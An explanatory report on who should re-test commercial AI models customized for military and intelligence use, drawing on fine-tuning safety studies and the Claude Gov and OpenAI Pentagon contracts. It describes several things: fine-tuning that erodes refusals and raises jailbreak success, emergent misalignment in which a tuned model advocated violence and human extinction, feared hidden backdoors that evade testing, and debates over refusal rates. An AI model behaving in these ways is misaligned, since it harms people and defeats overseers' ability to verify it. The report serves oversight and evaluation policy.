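# Who should re-test AI models customized for military use: developers, integrators or government customers

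## How a commercial model reaches a military user, and why it may need testing again

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies build them mainly for commercial customers, but armed forces and intelligence agencies also buy them for tasks such as summarizing reports, writing code and analyzing intelligence. Before release, the company that trained a model (the developer) runs safety evaluations on it. Its staff check, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it refuses requests it should refuse.

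The original test results apply to the model as it was when tested, but military and intelligence users often get a modified version. Someone may have trained the model further on specialist documents, relaxed a filter that would otherwise block questions about munitions, or connected the model to a database. Each change is a reason for "re-testing" or "re-evaluation", which means repeating the original tests or replacing them with better ones. Several organizations handle the model, and it isn't obvious which should do this work, because usually no single one both has the original tests and can see the model in use.

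### From developer to agency

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights to itself. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The developer trains the model to behave as it wants, including refusing some requests, and tests the result, which is called the base model. The developer also runs a safety stack around the base model, consisting of filters and classifiers that screen requests and answers, plus monitoring for abuse.

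At this point the developer can change any part of the system. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data, so that its weights change. It can loosen the safety stack for an approved customer without changing the weights. Or it can rewrite the system instructions, the text the model receives before every conversation. All three produce a customized model, though only fine-tuning alters the model in the narrow sense. Anthropic's Claude Gov, for national security customers, is a model customized by its developer.

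A cloud host, typically Amazon, Microsoft or Google, then runs the model on its servers. For secret work, these servers sit on networks with no connection to the public internet. The host has little reason to retrain the model, but monitoring that depends on the developer's own staff and data centers may not carry over. Hosts also run their own content filters, which they can tighten or loosen, and they sell fine-tuning as a service. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune models or had announced plans to. The customer uploads data and the vendor does the training, so a customer can have a model altered without ever holding its weights.

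An integrator, a contractor such as Palantir, Anduril or Scale AI, then builds the model into a working military system. Integrators write new system instructions and set up retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches stored documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. They may also add their own guardrails and give the model tools, such as for querying a database or sending a message. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for download, the integrator can also fine-tune it on its own machines without anyone's permission.

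The government customer, an agency or a military command, makes the last changes. It loads mission data, writes instructions for its staff, and decides who may log in and what staff may do with the model's answers. It may have negotiated a usage-policy exception, a contract term that permits something the developer's public rules forbid. It may also want the model trained on classified material that few people at the developer could lawfully read.

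Real deployments skip some of these steps and repeat others. The developer's control after delivery depends mostly on where the weights are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls available to a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the base model does not carry over to its derivatives, the models that others make by modifying it. Their paper is a policy proposal, and most of its evidence concerns people who set out to strip safeguards, rather than defense contractors tuning a model for logistics. The list is still useful for considering a classified network, which falls between these two cases.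 The weights stay under contract and nobody can repost them, but the developer may see little or nothing of what users do.

### The model, the system and the use

"Testing the AI" can mean at least three different jobs, and people who disagree about who should do it are sometimes talking about different ones.

Testing has three parts. The first is to test the model by itself, both for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, and for trained behavior, such as whether it refuses requests or deceives users. Developers do most of this work. The second is to test the assembled system, with its instructions, documents, tools and filters in place. The third is the operational test, in which the people who will use the system try it under realistic conditions, including time pressure and the kind of messy data they will have in the field.

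The gap between model and system shows up in civilian government work. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. The testers sent each chatbot prompts through a single interface and judged only its responses. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The two chatbots gave notably different responses, which the testers attributed to differences in configuration and context. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which adding document retrieval or slightly changing the system instructions made language models less safe, effects that testing the model alone would have missed.

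Testing the model separately still matters after a system test, because a filter can hide a change in the model underneath it. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a model and it starts answering requests it used to refuse, but the system passes because an output filter catches the answers. If another program office later reuses the model behind a different filter, the earlier result no longer applies, and no one will know the model's behavior has changed unless somebody tested it separately. Goh and colleagues raise a related concern that application testing may shift the burden away from frontier developers, and they insist that it should complement the developer's evaluations rather than replace them.

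Operational use adds failures that neither of the other tests can detect. An analyst with ten minutes may accept a summary that she would have checked if she had an hour. Conversely, some weaknesses matter less in practice than in tests. Goh and colleagues point out that a poor safety score need not rule out deployment where, for instance, users must log in under their own names, as most military networks presumably require.

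### What further training does to tested behavior

Whoever changes a model's instructions, tools or filters can at least see what they changed. The effects of fine-tuning are harder to see, because it can unintentionally change how safely the model behaves.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on several kinds of data, including ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on the ordinary data made both models less safe, though training on deliberately harmful examples had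 a larger effect. New training may overwrite old training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and training a model to be as helpful as possible may conflict with training it to refuse. The GPT-3.5 result is more relevant to government customers because the researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and had no direct access to the model's weights.

More recent work tests fine-tuned models that other people had already published, which are closer to what an organization adopting a model would encounter. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights) with one public fine-tune of each, made for purposes such as medicine, finance, programming or another language. They sent every model 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests phrased to get around a model's refusals, and measured the share that drew an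 unsafe answer. That share averaged 44.5 percent for the base models and 53.8 percent for the fine-tuned ones.

The change in failure rate varied widely between models. A version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini tuned for Chinese-language reasoning and science went from 25.7 to 58.0 percent, and a clinical version of the larger Phi-4 went from 25.2 to 39.9. A financial version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose only slightly, from 69.4 to 72.2, while a Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B became safer, falling from 40.5 to 32.1. Without the Phi-4-mini variant, the average rise drops from 9.3 points to about 6.8. The base models already failed on nearly half the prompts overall, so these figures are not a forecast for a well-defended commercial model.

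Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran a broader audit at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. They scored public fine-tunes of four open models on 15 benchmarks covering harmful compliance, help with cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability. On harmful compliance (their "safety" score), fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B were on average 4.9 points worse than the original, and those of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B were 2.3 points worse. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no average drop. Han and Takahashi seem right to call this pattern "not a uniform safety collapse".

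If anything, their averages may overstate the drop. They chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and deliberately included some whose makers had set out to weaken refusals. One of the eight models counted as fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B is actually the raw model from before instruction training. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points.

The audit also found that general ability fell in all four model families, by between 8.5 and 13.4 points, so an agency has reason to re-test a customized model for competence as well as safety. One fine-tune of Qwen3-1.7B, made for calling software functions, improved by 18 points on safety, but its score for excessive refusal got 30 points worse. The safety score probably rose partly because the model was refusing more requests of all kinds.

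Together, the two studies support re-testing more because of the spread of results than because of the average. Across the ten pairs in *NeST*, the change ranged from 8.4 points better to 32.3 points worse. Han and Takahashi found that a buyer could not rely on the stated task or the safety notes in a model's public description instead of measuring the change. As a shortcut, they also checked how far fine-tuning had moved the internal pattern associated with refusal, but this correlated only weakly with the measured damage. A fine-tuned model may be as safe as its parent, but the parent's test results aren't good evidence that it is.

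### How far to trust the measurements

The scores depend heavily on who or what grades them. When Behrouzi and colleagues re-scored their ten base models with a second automated judge, the average jailbreak success rate was 17.0 percent, compared with 44.5 percent under the first. Han and Takahashi took the majority verdict of three AI judges, but all three agreed on only 22.4 percent of items, and the researchers treat their effect sizes as rough indications. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada found that the choice of benchmark or judge can change the conclusion. They also found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges grade unreliably.

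Comparing a model before and after customization is meaningful only if both tests use the same prompts, judge and thresholds. If a contractor re-tests with a different benchmark, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the test. The contractor needs either the developer's original test suite or access to the unmodified base model so that it can run its own tests on both versions.

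*NeST* is mainly about restoring safety after fine-tuning, and its method reduced average jailbreak success in the ten fine-tuned models to 0.8 percent. But whoever applies the method must be able to train the model's weights. An agency that can only send prompts to a model could discover a problem of this kind and still have to ask someone else to fix it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

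The studies described so far concern models that refuse less. Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, which is bad behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues first showed this in a 2025 experiment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training data held secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material.

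Later results are mixed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models and got it consistently in 2, with the effect concentrated in the largest sizes. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce misalignment, but the results changed with seemingly minor properties of the training data, and much of what looked like a quick cure was due to the length of the example answers.

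Domingues and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a twin model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. They then measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and dangerous content, on subjects outside the training data. The twins showed almost none of the effect, so it probably comes from the bad answers and not from ordinary, well-meant training on a sensitive subject. Frank answers about weapons or deception operations are correct for a lawful military user, but only a test could show whether a model trained on them ends up like the twins or like the misaligned models. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways, which is a reason not to reduce a re-test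 to a single score.

### What no one has tested in public

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which are much less capable than the systems agencies now buy. The exceptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were leading commercial products when researchers tested them, and their results give little reason to think larger models hold up better. The experiments also don't test whether fine-tuning on specialist data makes a model more capable of dangerous tasks, as opposed to more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

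No public study appears to test a frontier model fine-tuned for military use. The closest is *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), which reports refusal rates for 31 public and 3 military models. The paper works with a military-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and treats refusals as a fault.

That last choice points to a problem with simply rerunning the developer's tests. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark based on military doctrine, also counts refusing a legitimate question as an error. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never made that error, whereas DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of doctrine. A model that starts answering more questions about weapons does worse on a civilian test, but it may be better for a military customer, unless it has also started answering questions about nerve agents. Someone has to decide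 which refusals a customized model should keep before anyone can test whether it kept them. That decision requires knowledge of lawful missions, which the agency has, and of the model's most dangerous abilities, which mainly the developer has.

### Who holds what

The table shows what each party normally has. The entries are inferences from the parties' roles, and individual contracts, many of which are classified, can change any entry.

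| | Developer | Cloud host | Integrator | Government customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Yes | Runs a copy under contract | Only for open-weight models | Only for open-weight models, or by special agreement |
| **Original test suite** | Yes | No | Public benchmarks only | Only if the developer shares it |
| **Mission data** | No | Stores it, without using it | The part its system needs | Yes |
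| **Security clearance** | Some staff | Staff who run classified sites | Many staff | Yes |
| **View of actual use** | On its own service; little or none on classified networks | Technical logs | Often, through system logs and support staff | Yes |
| **Power to stop deployment** | Can withdraw a hosted model if the contract allows; cannot recall published weights | Can cut off service, within its contract | Can withhold its own system | Yes |

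## Claude Gov: a customized model tested by its developer and delivered through Palantir

Claude Gov is perhaps the best-documented frontier model built for national security users, mostly because its developer and the Pentagon ended up in court. Anthropic announced it in June 2025 as a custom set of models for U.S. agencies that work in classified environments, some of which were already using it. The Pentagon had started in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in August 2026, in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. It describes in some detail who tests Claude Gov and who can see it working.

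### What Anthropic claimed about testing

Anthropic's only statement about testing in the announcement is that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Read literally, this means that Anthropic tested the customized models themselves, as it should, and not only the base models. But it named no tests, gave no version number and reported no results. A reader can't tell whether its staff repeated all of the tests or only some, or whether they tested the final version or an earlier one. The claim may well be true. Anthropic has the original tests and the unmodified base models, so it could properly compare the models before and after customization more easily than anyone else.

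Even if it did, the same tests may not have been enough, because Anthropic built these models to behave differently. It said they refuse less when handling classified information and are better at interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis. A standard set of harmful requests presumably contains no classified material, so a model could get the same score as commercial Claude and still act quite differently on the documents it was customized for. Measuring that difference requires test material that resembles the classified work, graders with security clearance, and a decision about which refusals the customization should have removed.

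The June statement also can't cover models that Anthropic hadn't made yet. In July 2025, when it won one of the Pentagon's AI agreements, Anthropic said it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". It mentioned its commitment to rigorous safety testing in general terms but didn't say who would test the prototypes.

### A permission is not a test

Besides customizing the model, Anthropic changed its contracts for these customers. In June 2024, a year before it announced Claude Gov, Anthropic began offering two of its commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, to intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud marketplace. It also wrote exceptions to its Usage Policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation,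 censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons stayed in place. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities are.

The later wording gives Anthropic more room. In Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a support article dated March 16, the company says it may tailor the restrictions for a government customer if, in its own judgment, the contract terms and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. It lists what it considers:

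- how suitable the models are for the proposed uses
- the agency's legal authorities
- whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Foreign intelligence analysis is still the only example of a permitted exception, and the ASL-2 limit is still there.

The Pentagon's terms were broader than that article suggests. By January 2026, according to Lin's order, the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from a conservative news site, adds weapons development to Lin's list. The article and the contract may be compatible, since the article gives foreign intelligence only as an example and Anthropic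 might not consider a lawful military operation "malicious".

Neither the 2024 terms nor the support article requires a new test when Anthropic grants an exception. The assessment of suitability comes closest, but Anthropic could base it on existing results. The ASL-2 limit restricts which models qualify, based on tests of what they can do, but it doesn't require anyone to test the newly permitted use.

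An exception by itself doesn't change the model, but it changes what should be tested. When a military cyber unit is allowed to ask for help breaking into a network, tests should check whether the model does this competently and whether it stays within the authorized targets. The developer's original tests may partly cover the first question, but they probably weren't designed for the second.

Conversely, models sometimes refuse requests that an agency makes for a legitimate purpose. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to Lin's order. Lin didn't describe what they changed or whether anyone tested the model again afterwards.

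### Amazon, Palantir and the Pentagon's own evaluations

Amazon runs Claude Gov for classified customers on Bedrock, its service for hosting AI models, as Anthropic's *Claude for government* sets out. Palantir is the integrator, and in July 2025 Anthropic said that Claude was already part of "mission workflows" on classified networks through the company. One Palantir system that used Claude was the Maven Smart System, which brings together intelligence from many sources and helps the military identify possible targets. (Claude for Government, a different product with a confusingly similar name, also runs in Palantir's cloud environment, but it is mainly for unclassified work.)

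The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. These approvals concern whether data is protected, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that the government has checked the model. Anthropic points out that FedRAMP and the Pentagon's equivalent levels certify cloud services, and that a model is only a component running inside one. A model in a secure cloud could still give dangerous or badly mistaken answers.

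Better evidence of testing comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on. According to Ramasamy, cloud providers and the Pentagon both test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They test its security and run their own evaluations, giving the model prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise this work, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

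If that is right, at least two organizations tested Claude Gov, which is more than the June 2025 announcement suggested. Ramasamy had a reason to emphasize the Pentagon's testing, because thorough testing would make it less plausible that Anthropic could sabotage a model unnoticed. But the government offered no evidence against his account, and its lawyers used his description in their own arguments, so the Pentagon's evaluations probably took place.

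The quality of the evaluations is much harder to judge. Lin's order contains no scores or pass marks. The "model baselines" might be commercial Claude, an earlier Claude Gov or a competitor's model, and only a comparison with the base model would show what the customization had changed. The evaluations seem to have focused on security and on whether the model could do the Pentagon's work, and they may not have included the developer's usual checks for dangerous capabilities.

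In Ramasamy's account, a new model triggers a new evaluation. Unlike ordinary software, a deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it. Palantir, however, could rewrite Maven's instructions or connect Maven to a new database without changing the model, and the account in Lin's order doesn't cover such changes.

### What Anthropic could see after delivery

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that monitor conversations in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are much weaker. According to Lin's order, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a deployed model. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but the company can't enforce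 it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

A test of commercial Claude with its real-time safeguards switched on would overstate the protection around Claude Gov, because that protection depends almost entirely on the model's training and on whatever controls the customer and its contractors add. The risk scores would help show whether the model behaves in the field as it did in tests, but the developer can't use them unless somebody passes them on.

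One episode suggests that it can be awkward for a developer to ask how its model is being used. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor supporting the Pentagon, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState reports that Anthropic filed press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The record before Lin didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law, or something else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

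Michael nevertheless cited the episode as one of his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Whatever the executive meant, a developer that can't see how its model is performing has to ask someone who can, and other developers may now hesitate to ask.

### Whether the customer's tests can be enough

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei defended the bans partly on technical grounds, telling Michael that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

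A contract restriction substituted for a test result. A customer that removes such a restriction needs its own evidence that the model is reliable enough, or at least access to the developer's. Lin's order reproduces no test results on reliability from either side.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. In a memorandum supporting the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and described the model as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

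On the first of these claims, the government conceded at a hearing that month that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without consent, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. It said that an audit was underway, but by August it still hadn't claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

The government then argued that some future version of Claude might arrive with a hidden change that the Pentagon's tests would miss. This argument is more serious, and it applies to re-testing generally, because a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances will look fine to a tester who doesn't happen to create them. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model extensively, including on the scenarios it plans to use the model for, and controls when a new one goes into service. She noted that the government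 had offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate, and she ruled the designation in her case unlawful. Her ruling leaves open whether the tests would catch a hidden change.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was less reassured. At the argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under that law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

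The majority no longer needed the claim about interference after deployment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

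The two courts applied different laws and also described Claude differently. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit. In an opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. Both could be partly right, because training might make Claude reluctant to help with surveillance in general, even though nobody at Anthropic can make a delivered model obey a particular clause.

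A fairly simple test could measure how often Claude Gov refuses such requests. Lin's order contains no refusal rate, though one would have been useful to both courts.

If the majority is right that testing by the customer leaves too much uncertainty, the remedy would seem to be for the developer to share more about how it trained the model, alongside the customer's own tests. Changing suppliers doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the companies that replaced Anthropic also train their models out of the Pentagon's sight. According to Lin's order, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the objection to trusting Anthropic.

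### Who re-tested Maven

In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin's preliminary injunction later that month suspended the measures in her case but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's estimate that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 10. Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

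An official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic made these claims without giving figures. Even if true, they are weak evidence about safety or accuracy, because users notice slow answers and refusals right away but may not notice a confidently stated mistake until much later, if at all.

In the remarks Vincent reported, no one said who tested Maven after the swap. If the Pentagon treats other vendors' models as Ramasamy said it treated Claude, it and its cloud providers evaluated the new models before approving them. Those evaluations would not have covered the assembled system. Palantir presumably wrote Maven's instructions and tool connections for Claude, and another model might interpret the same instruction differently, use a tool incorrectly or refuse different requests.

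Palantir is probably best placed to check, because it could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results. OpenAI and xAI could test their own models, but they would need Palantir's cooperation to test Maven. Whether Palantir or the Pentagon made such a comparison is unknown.

Anthropic still offers Claude Gov for classified work through Amazon. The company says the designation covers Pentagon contracts but not other federal agencies, so the question of who tests the model's next version still matters to those agencies.

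Such swaps are likely to become routine at the Pentagon. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, since the leading company can change from month to month. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Having several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind or withdraws, but it also multiplies the testing. If Maven used models from three companies and each released a new version every three months, someone would have to evaluate the assembled system twelve times a year, not counting any changes Palantir made.

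## OpenAI's and Google's classified contracts: who changes the safeguards and who tests the result

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was one of four that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The others were with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each of the four was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, according to the procurement database HigherGov. The companies were to build prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

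The public learned little about the terms for more than a year. Then the news site The Intercept sued for the records, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, describes the original agreements and their later amendments, many heavily redacted. Of the follow-up deals that put these companies' models on classified networks, the government had released only OpenAI's.

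Congress apparently knew little more. In a July 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that its classified AI contracts allow all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms of its contracts with eight companies and an account of how it tests their models to compare them.

### What all four companies agreed to exchange

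All four agreements let the companies receive sensitive information from the Pentagon, including "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on missions and threats. This could fix a weakness in the testing of Claude Gov, since a developer's standard tests presumably contain nothing resembling classified work. With a military benchmark, OpenAI or Google could check a customized model on the kind of task it was customized for.

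The provision permits this sharing, but the wording The Intercept quotes doesn't require it. A benchmark is also a fair test only if the developer hasn't trained the model on it, because otherwise a high score would mainly show that the model had seen the questions before. The provision mentions informing the companies' development work, though that phrase may apply only to the briefings. The Pentagon could keep some of the questions to itself so that the companies can't train on them.

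In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on "frontier AI model performance", case studies and where the technology is heading. They also run seminars and tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers talk through an imagined scenario. The reported terms mention neither the developer's original test suite nor access to the unmodified base model, so the Pentagon may still be unable to compare a model before and after customization.

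The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting" exercises, meant to help the Pentagon understand the dangers of upcoming models and features. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have so far included little evidence, and that relying on them creates a conflict of interest. Even a good forecast wouldn't replace a re-test, because it covers models the Pentagon doesn't have yet.

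The most important shared term for re-testing may be the hope that the collaboration will lead to "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Each round could change a model again, so a test done before the first round would be weak evidence about the version produced by the third. The quoted language includes no rule for repeating the tests between rounds.

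### OpenAI as the tester of its own "Mission Models"

As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list. The government redacted the descriptions of most of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* is about one that remained legible in a released document. The item is headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and the document describes mission models as OpenAI models designed for national security.

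When OpenAI launched its program for government customers in June 2025, it advertised custom models for national security, The Washington Times reported. It offered them only on "a limited basis", according to The American Bazaar (2025).

The heading appears in the part of the contract that lists what OpenAI has to deliver, so OpenAI is apparently responsible for at least some of the testing of its own customized models. This is practical, since OpenAI has the original tests and can retrain the model if it finds a problem. The Pentagon may also test the models, as it apparently did with each new version of Claude.

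But the heading doesn't show what OpenAI tests for, whether it compares the results with the base model's, or whether the Pentagon receives the results or only an assurance that they were good. It also doesn't show what happens after the "refinement". If refinement means further training, it produces a model that nobody has tested yet. Competent engineers would presumably test again, but it isn't known whether the contract requires them to.

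The heading also appears in the February 27, 2026 amendment, which covers classified networks, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. It is therefore fairly well established that OpenAI agreed to work on testing Mission Models, but there is almost no evidence of what that work involves.

### The disputed definition

One released version of an amendment labeled P00003 defines Mission Models as models that OpenAI designed for national security and that have "minimal refusal rates". Whether OpenAI ever agreed to that wording is in dispute.

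There were good reasons to think the version with the refusal clause was final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was.

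Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days after withdrawing the confirmation, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date.

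OpenAI's account is more definite. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon proposed the language in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than Evans's because it doesn't rule out an earlier contract that the parties have since replaced, but the two statements are consistent.

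The signed page from February shows only that the parties agreed to something called P00003, not which text was attached. HigherGov lists a change that extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, but it doesn't reproduce the wording either.

OpenAI's denial is probably accurate as far as it goes. It is specific, and the release of the correct document would expose it if it were false. Still, both parties have reason to distance themselves from the phrase, and either could have ended the argument by producing the contract. When TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* summarized the dispute in mid-September, OpenAI had not published it. (The Intercept has a conflict of its own, which it discloses: it is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

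Even if the denials are entirely true, Evans's account still implies that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Both denials concern a particular phrase, and neither spokesman told The Intercept what definition replaced it or how often the Mission Models refuse.

### What a refusal-rate target would reward

The Pentagon would understandably want fewer refusals. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it declined. Refusing is reasonable when the user is an anonymous member of the public, but it makes the model useless to an officer whose job is to plan lawful strikes.

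Measuring success by refusal rate causes a problem if the developer refines a model to refuse as little as possible. The developer's original safety test gives the model credit for refusing harmful requests, so each improvement under the contract could count as a failure on that test.

Neither measure identifies the model that a military customer should want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test has 200 requests that a commercial model is supposed to refuse. A military user could lawfully make 100 of them, such as a request to rank targets for a strike. The other 100 ask for help making a nerve agent, which the model shouldn't give to anyone.

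| Invented example | Lawful military requests refused (of 100) | Nerve-agent requests refused (of 100) | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| **Version A** | 5 | 95 | 50% |
| **Version B** | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| **Version C** | 5 | 5 | 5% |

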